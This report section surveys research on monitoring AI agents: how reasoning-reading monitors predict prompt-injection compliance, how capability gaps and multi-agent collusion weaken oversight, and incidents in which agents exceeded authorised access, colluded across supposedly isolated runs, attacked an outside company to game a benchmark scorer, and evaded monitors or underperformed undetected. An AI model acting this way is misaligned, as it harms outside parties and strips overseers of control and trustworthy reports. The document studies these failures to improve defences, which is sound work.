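Here $p(s)$ is the probability that the worker obeys from starting point $s$, and $\bar{y}$ is the overall share of runs in which it obeys. $V$ is 1 if repeated runs from the same starting point always give the same result, and 0 if the worker is equally likely to obey from every starting point.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, $V$ was 0.91 when the worker acted without reasoning first and 0.62 when it reasoned. With reasoning, more than a third of the variation therefore arose after the worker had read the instruction, and a monitor that knows only what the worker has read cannot predict that part. Results differed for other workers. For SmolLM3-3B, also a small model, $V$ was only 0.25 with or without reasoning.

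The next step was to cut the reasoning off partway and let the worker finish it four times from the same point. On the banking tasks, the first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of the variation that had still been open when the worker read the instruction. The first half settled 55%, and the first 70% settled 62%. Since $V$ was 0.66 on these tasks, the share of all variation settled after 30% of the reasoning was

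$$0.66 + (1 - 0.66) \times 0.36 \approx 0.78$$

This share rose to 0.84 at the halfway point and 0.87 at 70%. The reasoning therefore helped determine what the worker did, rather than just justifying a decision the worker had already made, so a monitor has good reason to read it.

The same continuations show how well a monitor could do. A run should score higher if the worker obeys in three of four continuations from its reasoning than if it obeys in none. Jia and colleagues ranked runs this way and calculated the AUROC of the ranking, which they call the decision ceiling. They compared only runs from the same starting point, so a monitor that recognises a risky situation but cannot tell what the worker will do in it gets an AUROC of 0.5.

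They had chosen two weak monitors in advance, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Flash without reasoning. After seeing the results, they added GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning as strong ones. On the banking tasks, with Qwen3-8B as the worker, the AUROCs were:

| Reasoning read | Ceiling | GPT-4o | DeepSeek without reasoning | DeepSeek with reasoning | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
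| 30% | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Across all the settings tested, the weak monitors fell 0.09 to 0.28 short of the ceiling, and the shortfall was statistically significant in all 15 comparisons. The strong monitors fell 0.03 to 0.17 short, and the shortfall was significant in only 3 of 18 comparisons. Each setting had only 32 to 39 starting points, too few to reliably detect a shortfall of about 0.10, so the non-significant results don't show that the strong monitors reached the ceiling.

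GPT-4o, one of the weaker monitors, could tell to some extent which situations were dangerous, but it was close to chance at telling which runs from the same starting point would go wrong. When Jia and colleagues replaced each run's score with GPT-4o's average score for that run's starting point, the AUROC across all the banking runs was 0.64 after 30% of the reasoning. An ordinary AUROC mixes the two abilities, so it can make a monitor look as if it predicts the worker's behaviour when it mostly recognises risky situations.

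A monitor's AUROC can fall short of the ceiling for two reasons. The monitor may misread evidence in the text, or the text may not show what the worker is already set to do, because an outside reader could not predict how the worker will continue from it. To distinguish these, Jia and colleagues examined the reasoning that the monitor had missed.

Most of the weak monitors' misses seem to come from misreading the worker's reasoning. In 33 runs on the banking tasks, the worker obeyed the attacker and did so again in all four continuations from the halfway point of its reasoning. At that point, both weak monitors scored 9 of the 33 runs below 30, although the reasoning in 7 of those 9 discussed the planted instruction. In another run, the worker wondered whether the attacker's account was a different account or just a typing error. Both weak monitors gave this run one of their lowest scores,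 while all three strong monitors flagged it.

The strong monitors' early misses were different because the reasoning often had not yet mentioned the planted instruction. After 30% of the reasoning, two strong monitors both gave low scores to 6 banking runs and 9 team-chat runs in which the worker was already bound to obey that instruction. The reasoning had not mentioned it in 3 of the banking runs and 6 of the team-chat runs. One banking worker looked for last month's bill, decided that the user's message was unclear, and then changed the account password as the attacker wanted. The first half of its reasoning contained nothing about a password, and every monitor that read that half scored it near zero. A stronger model would probably have done no better.

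Flagging every mention of the planted instruction would not have worked. On the banking tasks, most of the workers that obeyed the instruction discussed it early in their reasoning, but so did nearly half of those that refused. The monitor has to judge whether the reasoning is leading towards obeying or refusing, and the weaker models had trouble with this.

Weaker monitors could do better when the prompt made them write out a prediction first. Jia and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash without reasoning to write a sentence or two about which tool the worker would use next, and with what inputs, before giving its estimate. On the banking tasks, its shortfall dropped from 0.22–0.25 to 0.08–0.11. The monitor was reading the same text as before, so it had been missing evidence that it was able to use. The remaining shortfall was significant.

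The study also tests separately whether the monitor understands the worker's actions. The monitor saw the tool calls that the worker made in each continuation, the user's request, and the tool output containing the planted instruction. This time, the prompt did not point out the instruction. GPT-4o fell 0.17 to 0.38 short of the ceiling because it had trouble working out which actions served the attacker and which served the user. When the prompt stated the attacker's goal, GPT-4o could recognise the actions that served it, and fell at most 0.06 short. GPT-5 came within 0.01 to 0.04 of the ceiling without being told the goal.

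These results come from one benchmark, and the tests of monitors that read the workers' reasoning used Qwen3 models as the workers. Those monitors all used the same basic prompt, and a better one might have narrowed the difference between weak and strong monitors. They also had help that operators usually can't provide, because operators of real systems don't know in advance what an attacker has planted.

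### When more information makes a monitor worse

Missing evidence may explain some misses, but Arike, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?*, found that current monitors often detect sabotage better when they have less information. They tested monitors in three environments where workers had to carry out sabotage without being caught, and varied how much of the workers' reasoning and actions the monitors could read.

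They then used this effect to build the two-stage monitor that Ben-Levi and colleagues later adopted, in which the scoring stage is given only the selected excerpts. With GPT-4.1-mini in one of the coding environments, its detection rate was 16.8 percentage points higher than that of the next-best method. In the other settings, it did about as well as the alternatives or better.

Extra text can make misbehaviour harder to catch in at least two ways. It gives the monitor more to search through, so a weak model may overlook the important line. It also gives the worker more room to explain its actions. Arike and colleagues found that monitors gained more from filtering when the reasoning they scored was longer, which is consistent with both explanations. The workers were also much easier to catch when they had no information about the monitor, so having that information may change what a worker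 writes.

However, METR's monitors caught far more covert side tasks when they could read the worker's chain of thought. The two findings could both be true if the value of the reasoning depends on its content. The monitor gets direct evidence when a worker writes down its side task, but several pages of plausible justification make the task harder to detect. An operator cannot know in advance which kind of reasoning a worker will produce.

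### A monitor persuaded by the worker's reasoning

An incident with Claude Mythos 5 shows how much the worker's reasoning can matter. In a security exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target. Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its chain of thought, the model repeatedly stated that everything it could reach was simulated.

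In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its new monitors for finished transcripts, which read the chain of thought, would have missed the incident. The worker's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that no real harm was taking place. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, an article about the assessment, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it could not.

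The source of these two figures is somewhat uncertain. Diario TI (2026), a technology news site, attributes them to METR, which reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report in October. That review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's own report, so Anthropic probably made the measurements even if the figures come from the review.

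The figures describe a single transcript and are not detection rates. A worker can take many harmless steps during an attack, so 50% might be close to everything worth flagging, or it might include false alarms. The figures also don't show how often the monitor would flag ordinary work without the chain of thought. But the difference is very large, and the actions were the same both times. The tool calls and their results contained the evidence the monitor needed, and adding the worker's explanation made the monitor discount that evidence.

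One possible cause is confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence to fit existing beliefs. A monitor that has read dozens of statements that the network is simulated may interpret the next sign of a real network as a realistic detail of the simulation, which makes it easier to interpret later signs the same way.

When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from the incident in isolation, they judged the outputs to come from real systems 79% of the time, according to noze. During the incident, the model recognised this for only 1% of its actions. It attributed the outputs to a simulation for 72% and ignored the question for the remaining 27%. The model seems to have been able to interpret the evidence correctly, but it rarely did so in the context of its own earlier reasoning. This evidence is about the worker, so we can only infer that the monitor went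 wrong in the same way.

A simpler possible explanation is that the monitor judged the actions correctly but relied on a false statement, which it had not checked, that the environment was a simulation. If that had been true, the actions would have harmed nobody and a low score would have been reasonable. If this explanation is right, the monitor needed reliable information about the network from a source other than the worker, though a biased monitor might dismiss even that information.

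A more capable monitor might resist a misleading explanation that a weaker one accepts. The results of Jia and colleagues support this to some extent, since all three strong monitors rejected the explanation of a typing error. Anthropic's monitors for internal use were weaker than the models they watched, according to Diario TI's summary of the August risk report. A stronger model might therefore have doubted the claim about the simulation. A direct test would be to give such a model the Mythos 5 transcript, including the chain of thought, and see how much it flags.

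Greater capability may not be enough. Mythos 5 was a very capable model, yet it still found reasons to discount strong evidence. When Ben-Levi and colleagues gave their monitors hints, the more capable ones almost stopped overlooking attacks, but they still explained many of them away or scored them too low. As monitors become more capable, they seem to get better at noticing attacks before they get better at doubting the worker's account of them.

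Hiding the chain of thought from the monitor would not solve the problem in every case either. According to noze, Anthropic's coding monitor, which never sees the worker's prose, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions. It would have blocked only 7% of the actions in another incident, where an internal research model also broke into real systems, because that model's actions looked too much like an ordinary security exercise. The monitors that read the chain of thought caught this second incident, although the Mythos 5 transcript had misled them.

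## When the workers are more capable than the monitor

An unchanged monitor can become less effective as developers replace the workers with more capable models. This happens if the detection rate depends on the capability gap, meaning how much more capable the worker is than the monitor. Each new generation of workers then needs a better monitor. If the detection rate depends only on the monitor's own ability, a monitor that is good enough for this year's workers will also be good enough for next year's.

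METR found some evidence that the capability gap between worker and monitor matters. It paired workers and monitors with different time horizons and measured how often a worker completed a covert side task without the monitor flagging the run. Workers succeeded more often when they were more capable and less often when the monitor was. When the monitors could not read the workers' reasoning, the success rate rose with the ratio of the worker's time horizon to the monitor's. This correlation isn't enough to fully separate the effect of the gap from that of the monitor's own capability, because a more capable monitor usually also has a lower ratio. The results are also limited because few of the workers made much effort to hide what they were doing.

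*FormalJudge* (2026) made a more direct comparison, using four sizes of Qwen2.5 model as both workers and monitors. Each monitor judged 200 deceptive and 200 honest transcripts from workers of each size. Accuracy fell substantially as the workers got larger, and smaller monitors were less accurate than larger ones. The comparison covered only one family of models, so the pattern may not hold for others.

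Some misses have little to do with how capable the worker or the monitor is. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), nine monitors had to notice values of the wrong kind for the requested field, such as a phone number where a date belongs. They fell 30 to 49 percentage points short of the best possible score. The shortfall had no detectable link to their general capability, although a test of nine models could detect only a strong link. Once the prompt told them what to compare, they scored 99.7% or higher, so changing the prompt was a better remedy than using a more expensive monitor.

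### Elo ratings for each side

The most detailed model of the capability gap comes from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an adversary, usually the more capable of the two, that tries to defeat the oversight. They measure skill with Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to predict results. If a player's rating is Δ points below the opponent's, the player's chance of winning is

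$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\Delta/400}}$$

A player's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player 200 points behind wins about 24% of games, one 400 points behind about 9%, and one 800 points behind about 1%.

Engels and colleagues rate each model separately as an overseer and as an adversary in each game, because a model may be better at one role than the other. They compare these ratings with the model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The Arena rating is an imperfect measure of capability, since people may vote for a pleasant answer over a correct one.

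In their model, skill at a game rises with general capability, but only between a minimum and a maximum. Below the minimum, a player is so weak that a little more capability doesn't help, like a toddler at chess. Above the maximum, the player already plays perfectly, as any competent adult does at noughts and crosses. They first tested this by having language models write programs that played a simple counting game against one another. The programs' ratings roughly followed the predicted curve.

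Between the plateaus, the model assumes that each rating rises in a straight line. If the overseer has general rating $g$ and the adversary has general rating $g + \Delta$, the adversary's advantage in the game is

$$E_H - E_G = c + (m_H - m_G)\,g + m_H\,\Delta$$

The slopes $m_G$ and $m_H$ measure how much the overseer and the adversary, respectively, gain from general capability. The constant $c$ reflects how far the rules favour one side.

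Whether the overseer's own level or its gap from the adversary matters therefore depends on the game. If both sides gain equally from capability, the middle term disappears and only the gap matters. If adversaries gain nothing from capability, $m_H$ is zero, the gap drops out, and only the overseer's level matters. If adversaries gain more than overseers, oversight gets harder as both sides improve, even when the gap stays the same.

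### The four games

Engels and colleagues estimated these slopes by having up to 14 models play one another in four games.

In Mafia, the overseers are five villagers who try to identify one secret opponent, who eliminates a player each night. Every day, the surviving players discuss their suspicions and vote one player out.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the overseer acts as judge, deciding which answer is right without seeing the source text.

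In Backdoor Code, the adversary adds a hidden flaw to a working program, and the overseer inspects the code. The adversary wins only if the program still passes its normal tests, gives a wrong output on a chosen input, and gets past the overseer. The overseer judged each of the 225 programs five times and took the majority verdict.

Wargames is a role-play in which an AI tries to escape from a fictional company and a monitor tries to stop it. Each simulated month, both list five actions, and a third model narrates what happens. After five months, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped. Each pair of models played 50 times.

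Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an adversary 400 general Elo points above the overseer:

| Game | Overseer's rating as capability rises | Adversary's rating as capability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than the adversary's | Rises | 13.5% |
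| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The simple Elo formula gives a player about a 9% chance of winning with a 400-point deficit in the game itself. A 400-point gap in general capability can produce a larger or smaller deficit in the game, depending on how steeply each side's skill at the game rises with general capability and on which side the rules favour. The results for Backdoor Code and Wargames are close to 9% by coincidence. In Wargames, more capable adversaries hardly did better than weaker ones, so the overseer's low success rate presumably reflects how hard the game was for it.

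The 51.7% result in Debate is almost no better than chance, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other three games, a player choosing at random would almost never win.

These estimates also go beyond the data. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The estimates assume that the fitted lines keep the same slope at higher levels. They also allow a chain of overseers and use the number of steps that gives the best result, so a single overseer would do no better.

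In Backdoor Code, more capable adversaries won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the overseer than those of less capable adversaries. Overseers therefore won less often against more capable adversaries, although their detection rate, as this report defines it, did not get worse. METR's main measure also depends partly on the worker's ability to do the task, since a worker has to complete its side task to count as uncaught.

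### A chain of overseers

An operator might bridge a large capability gap in smaller steps. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one. Once that model has passed, it oversees a stronger one still, and so on up to the model the operator wants to use. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

Every step has to succeed, so the chance of success for the whole chain is the product of the chances at each step. More steps make each one easier but add another opportunity to fail. If both slopes are 1 and the chain divides the gap Δ into $n$ equal steps, the overall chance is

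$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{\,(h + \Delta/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

where $h$ is the adversary's advantage over an equally capable overseer. A negative $h$ means that the game favours the overseer. For a gap of 800 points, the formula gives:

| Overseer's win rate against an equally capable adversary | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 91% | 9% | 25% | 33% |
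| 99% | 50% | 83% | 88% |

A chain can help a great deal when overseers have a strong advantage over equally capable adversaries, but it makes oversight worse when they don't. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when overseers and adversaries of equal capability are evenly matched. In three of their four games (Mafia, Debate and Wargames), the best chain gets longer as the capability gap grows, because overseers gain more from capability than adversaries do. In the fourth, Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but one step is best again at larger gaps.

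The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and note that errors in a real chain could compound. Models often share blind spots, as the best monitors did in tests by Deshpande and colleagues.

A model that passes one step must also be trustworthy enough to oversee the next model, and ordinary monitoring can't establish this. If a monitor reads a worker's transcripts and finds nothing wrong, the worker may have behaved well, or the monitor may have missed something. Even a model that behaves well as a coding agent might not honestly report a stronger model's misbehaviour. A chain therefore also needs some way to train or test each model before it oversees the next one.

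### How far monitoring resembles these games

A monitor has some advantages that the overseers in these games lack. A villager in Mafia has only conversation and votes as evidence, and the monitor in Wargames has only its own side's account. The monitor at the online shop can read the commands the release agent ran and, if the developer includes them, the results.

The monitor also gets more than one chance to catch a misbehaving agent. If it has a 9% chance of catching each of ten harmful actions, and the detections are independent, it has a 61% chance of catching at least one. In practice, the benefit is smaller because a monitor that misreads one action will often misread the next for the same reason. Repeated checks also help less when the first action does all the damage.

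Checking a piece of work can be simpler than doing it. The monitor doesn't need to be able to build a checkout page to recognise that the release agent used a password nobody gave it. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which studies oversight of stronger models by weaker ones, notes that many researchers have improved a strong model with feedback from small, specialised checkers. *FormalJudge* uses formal verification for part of the judgment, meaning that software checks logically whether a stated rule holds. Its accuracy stayed above 90% for workers of every size, whereas ordinary monitors became less accurate as the workers grew.

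Workers may also cooperate with oversight, as in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025). At each step the agent either acts alone or asks the human, while the human either trusts it or steps in. In one simulation, an agent had to cross a grid containing lava. The overseer didn't know the goal and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. The agent learned to ask when it was near the lava, and it reached its goal without entering any. The overseer could be much less capable than the agent because it only had to recognise immediate danger. However, it could intervene only when the agent asked, so this arrangement doesn't protect against an agent that conceals what it is doing.

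The gap in capability is likely to matter most in specialist work. Suppose one of the shop's agents rewrites the code that encrypts customers' card numbers. A monitor with little knowledge of cryptography can read every line and still be unable to assess whether the new method is secure. Even if it finds a weakness, it may not be able to tell whether the agent introduced it on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that many highly destructive actions in its tests were incriminating enough for a monitor to flag from the actions alone, but that deliberately poor work on a research task is much harder to tell apart from a lack of ability.

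Misbehaviour is also much rarer in real work than in the games. The villagers know that one player is guilty. In Backdoor Code, every program that reaches the overseer contains a backdoor, so an overseer that flagged everything would never lose. A real monitor reads mostly harmless work, so it needs a higher threshold for flagging, which lowers its detection rate. The success rates that Engels and colleagues report therefore can't be used to predict how well a deployed monitor would do. The reason the games differ, which is how much each side gains from being more capable, does carry over.

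### Reading a stronger worker's reasoning

Developers have been able to narrow the gap without a stronger monitor by letting the monitor read the worker's chain of thought. A weak monitor may be unable to work out the purpose of a clever action, but it can often understand the worker's statement of that purpose. METR measured a large gain with GPT-5 as the worker, averaged over monitors as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the worker, the average detection rate rose only from 72% to 78%, possibly because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning.

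Researchers knew early on that this advantage might not last. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) listed questions to settle before anyone relied on monitorability, including whether models would hide their reasoning if they knew a monitor was reading it. Monitorability here means how easily a monitor can detect a worker's misbehaviour from what the worker produces.

In October 2025, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether the reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. The frontier models of the time did well on both, but the method measures how models reason by default and does not test models that are trying to evade a monitor. OpenAI found that models had surprisingly little control over their chains of thought,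 which suggested that they would also have trouble disguising their reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, weakened that reassurance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could sometimes get past the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection.

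The standard tests, in which nobody told Astra to hide anything, provide better evidence about the capability gap. A monitor answered questions about what the worker had done, such as whether a hint had influenced the worker's answer. According to the system card, the monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was as capable as the worker when Sol was also the worker, and weaker when the worker was Astra. OpenAI scored the monitor on both its detection rate and how well it left harmless cases alone.

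The scores were lower for Astra than for Sol at most output lengths when the monitor read only the chain of thought or read everything, but higher for Astra when it read only the actions and outputs. If the capability gap had been the main problem, one would expect all three scores to be lower for Astra.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs and are sometimes empty. With longer chains of thought, most of the difference disappeared, though in a few tests Astra still gave reasons that hid what had influenced it. A stronger monitor would gain little from a chain of thought that doesn't contain the evidence. Some of the better scores on actions reflect flaws in the tests, and in one task Astra scored better only because it concealed a violation less skilfully than Sol did.

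Astra writes less partly because it can complete a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. OpenAI cites tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. But more tasks now fall into that category, and for those tasks a monitor that reads everything has little more information than one that reads only the actions.

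Although Astra is less monitorable, OpenAI reports that it violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, it also received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. If the system that raised those flags relied on Astra's chain of thought, some of the drop could come from its chain of thought revealing less.

If its next models show similar declines, OpenAI expects that it would soon have much less confidence in its current monitoring for many kinds of misbehaviour. It is looking for ways to reverse the trend and for alternatives, such as monitoring a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before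 the model writes anything (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). Their main concern was that competitors would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. OpenAI is fairly sure that looped transformers did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

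## Monitoring several agents at once

Monitoring also gets harder as the number of agents grows, even if the agents are no more capable, partly because there is more text to read. Three agents produce roughly three times as much text as one, so the monitor must either skim each transcript or read a much longer record, and monitors miss more in long records. A group can also misbehave in ways that no single transcript shows.

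Suppose the agent fixing the online shop's checkout page finds the administrator's password. It puts the password in the settings file that all three agents share and tells the release agent in a message that uploads should work now. The release agent reads its settings as usual, logs in and finishes the release. Its transcript shows a login with a password from the normal place, while the checkout agent's transcript shows a small change to a settings file and a helpful message. Only a monitor that reads both transcripts and connects them can find out that an agent with permission to upload code now controls the customer records.

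Agents can also start other agents, or hand work to agents that are already running. Suppose the release agent starts a helper and tells it to log in as administrator, which the engineer never permitted. A monitor that compares the helper's actions only with the release agent's instructions will find that they match. To detect the problem, the monitor has to check whether the permission came from a person.

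Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitoring systems are particularly likely to miss coordination that is visible only across the whole group.

### One compromised agent and a colluding pair

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested this directly with *ORBIT*, a framework for trying out attacks and defences in systems of several agents. In its main coding test, GPT-5.4 agents worked at the same time in one copy of a real software project, each on a different reported bug. In some runs, one agent was compromised, meaning it was instructed to fix its bug and also secretly add a security flaw. In other runs, two agents colluded, secretly working together against the system's purpose. Each made a change that was harmless on its own, but the two changes together formed a flaw.

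The monitor was GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model than the workers. It gave each message and tool call a suspicion score from 0 to 1, without access to any history. If the score was 0.5 or higher, the system blocked the action and notified the worker. A second defence, the guardian, used the same model and threshold but also received the agent's earlier messages. Hagag and colleagues also tried adding a security warning to the workers' own prompts, and having a separate model without tools summarise everything the workers' tools returned.

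Each condition covered the same 50 tasks. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Defence | One compromised agent | Colluding pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% (58–83) | 30% (19–44) |
| Monitor, one action at a time | 12% (6–24) | 30% (19–44) |
| Guardian, with the agent's history | 12% (6–24) | 34% (22–48) |
| Warning in the workers' prompts | 64% (50–76) | 40% (28–54) |
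| Summaries of tool outputs | 48% (35–62) | 24% (14–37) |

The monitor cut the compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points (interval 46 to 74) but left the colluding pair's unchanged. With only 50 tasks, the interval for the pair runs from a 14-point drop to a 14-point rise, so the monitor could have prevented up to about half of the pair's successes without the test detecting it. The monitor's interventions show the difference more clearly. At the same threshold, it intervened repeatedly when one agent was compromised but blocked almost nothing when two agents colluded.

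The summaries had the lowest success rate against the pair, perhaps because they dropped the notes the two agents left for each other. But the 6-point difference could easily be chance, and the summaries also reduced the workers' bug-fix rate by 9.2 points.

Hagag and colleagues attribute the result to how the attack was divided. A single edit that adds a dangerous command looks suspicious, but each half of a divided flaw looks like normal development. The guardian's memory kept a separate history for each agent, so the guardian never reviewed both halves together.

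The monitor's instructions may also have contributed. The blocking criteria that Hagag and colleagues published cover injected instructions and compromised agents, but not collusion. The monitor might have done somewhat better if its instructions had described divided attacks. On the other hand, the attacks followed fixed templates and did not adapt to the defences, so all the defences would probably do worse against a determined attacker.

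Collusion also doesn't always benefit the agents that collude. In another ORBIT test, agents divided software tasks among themselves, and three quarters of the agents had instructions to favour one another. Even without any defence, the colluding agents gained no measurable advantage over the honest ones with any of the models tested, so a monitor had no successful attack to prevent.

### Would a stronger monitor catch the pair?

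GPT-5 Nano served as both monitor and guardian in every ORBIT test, so the results don't show how collusion detection varies with the monitor's capability. There is a case where capability could not help at all. Suppose that honest workers make changes like those of the colluding agents just as often as the colluding agents do. Then for a monitor that reads one change $x$ at a time,

$$\Pr[\text{score}(x) > t \mid \text{collusion}] = \Pr[\text{score}(x) > t \mid \text{harmless}]$$

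at every threshold $t$. The detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so the AUROC is 0.5 for the weakest model and for the strongest.

Real colluding agents are unlikely to be so inconspicuous. In the coding test, each one made a change that its assigned bug did not require. A capable monitor with access to the assignment might have treated that change as suspicious, but the monitor that judged single actions did not have the assignment. The guardian had more information, and a stronger model in that role might have used it better.

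To separate the effect of capability from the effect of seeing all the agents' transcripts, an experiment could have a weak monitor and a strong one each read the transcripts separately and together. ORBIT covers only one of these four conditions, the weak monitor reading them separately. Both factors probably matter. Giving a weak monitor both transcripts would supply the missing evidence, but it would also double the text and require the monitor to connect steps across two agents' work, which weak models have trouble doing even within one transcript. A strong model may gain more from reading the transcripts together, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it looked for reward hacks in several transcripts at once, though finding collusion is a different task.

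As the number of agents grows, it soon becomes impossible for a monitor to read everything together. A group of $n$ agents contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the shop's three workers form 3 pairs, while 1,200 agents form 719,400. A group-level monitor therefore has to choose what to compare. It makes sense to look where one agent affects another, such as in messages, shared files, and passwords that one agent finds and another uses. In a coding project, the monitor could also inspect the combined code, which would contain the complete flaw, but it would still have to judge whether the flaw was deliberate.

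### How false alarms accumulate

False alarms already add up over one long session, and every extra worker adds more harmless actions. With a false-alarm rate $f$ per action and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ harmless actions is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per action, a worker that takes 200 harmless actions has a 63% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. With three such workers, the chance is 95%, and the operator can expect an average of three false alarms a night. To keep the chance for the whole group at 5%, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0085% (one in roughly 11,700 actions), which is nearly sixty times lower.

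Errors are usually not independent. In ORBIT, the monitor wrongly blocked 27 actions across 50 harmless coding tasks. If those errors had fallen at random on tasks of equal length, about 42% of the tasks would have had at least one, but only 28% (14 tasks) did. The errors were clustered, perhaps because some tasks were longer or because a worker kept repeating the kind of action that the monitor misjudged. Clustering leaves more tasks without a false alarm but doesn't change the total number of false alarms.

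Hagag and colleagues also measured what it costs to reduce false alarms by raising the threshold:

| Threshold | Compromised agent's success with the monitor | Actions wrongly blocked by the monitor | Compromised agent's success with the guardian | Actions wrongly blocked by the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% (6–24) | 27 | 12% (6–24) | 31 |
| 0.8 | 20% (11–33) | 10 | 24% (14–37) | 5 |
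| 0.9 | 30% (19–44) | 3 | 32% (21–46) | 4 |

At a threshold of 0.9, the monitor cut the compromised agent's success rate from an undefended 72% to 30%. That 42-point reduction is 70% of the 60-point reduction at the lower threshold, although the paper describes the higher threshold as giving up most of the benefit. The higher threshold also produced only a ninth as many false alarms, so it could be the better setting for an operator with many agents.

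False alarms did little harm in ORBIT, as in Anthropic's system, because a worker tried another approach when its action was wrongly blocked. The workers fixed slightly fewer bugs at the 0.5 threshold, but the 3.5-point difference could have been due to chance.

Checking every action also takes time. When Hagag and colleagues ran the task-sharing test with frontier models as workers, the monitor was so slow that the agents completed only about 40% of their turns before the time limit. The researchers left those runs out of the results.

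### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified vulnerability. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to message one another through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

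Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified vulnerability. The agents began looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

METR found that the agents often acknowledged in their chains of thought that what they were doing was unintended. One noted that the user had authorised access only to the target server and not to Hugging Face's systems. Another concluded that a fellow agent's activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A monitor that read a single transcript, including the chain of thought, would have had plenty to flag. The transcripts therefore suggest a different picture from the one Arora gave The Indian Express, that none of the agents looked suspicious individually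 and the danger emerged only from the group. The incident also differs from the collusion in ORBIT, where each agent's actions seemed harmless in isolation. METR did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so its account doesn't explain why nobody stopped the agents earlier.

Even so, a monitor that watched the whole group could have detected the problem sooner and with less effort. The attack built up over several days, and the table lists some of the signs:

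| Time (UTC) | What happened | What a group-level monitor would have had to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage of the package store | Total use far above what the tasks required |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in three hours | Contact between agents that should have been isolated |
| From 9 July | One agent gave out hundreds of assignments | Agents taking orders from another agent |
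| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent posted working Hugging Face credentials for the others | Credentials passing from one agent to many |
| 11 July | The share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% | Agents with different tasks turning to the same outside target |

The outage on 4 July did alert people at OpenAI. The company investigated, paused some evaluations, and switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages agents had left there. OpenAI let experiments restart on 7 July. By the next evening, newly launched agents had started leaving messages again.

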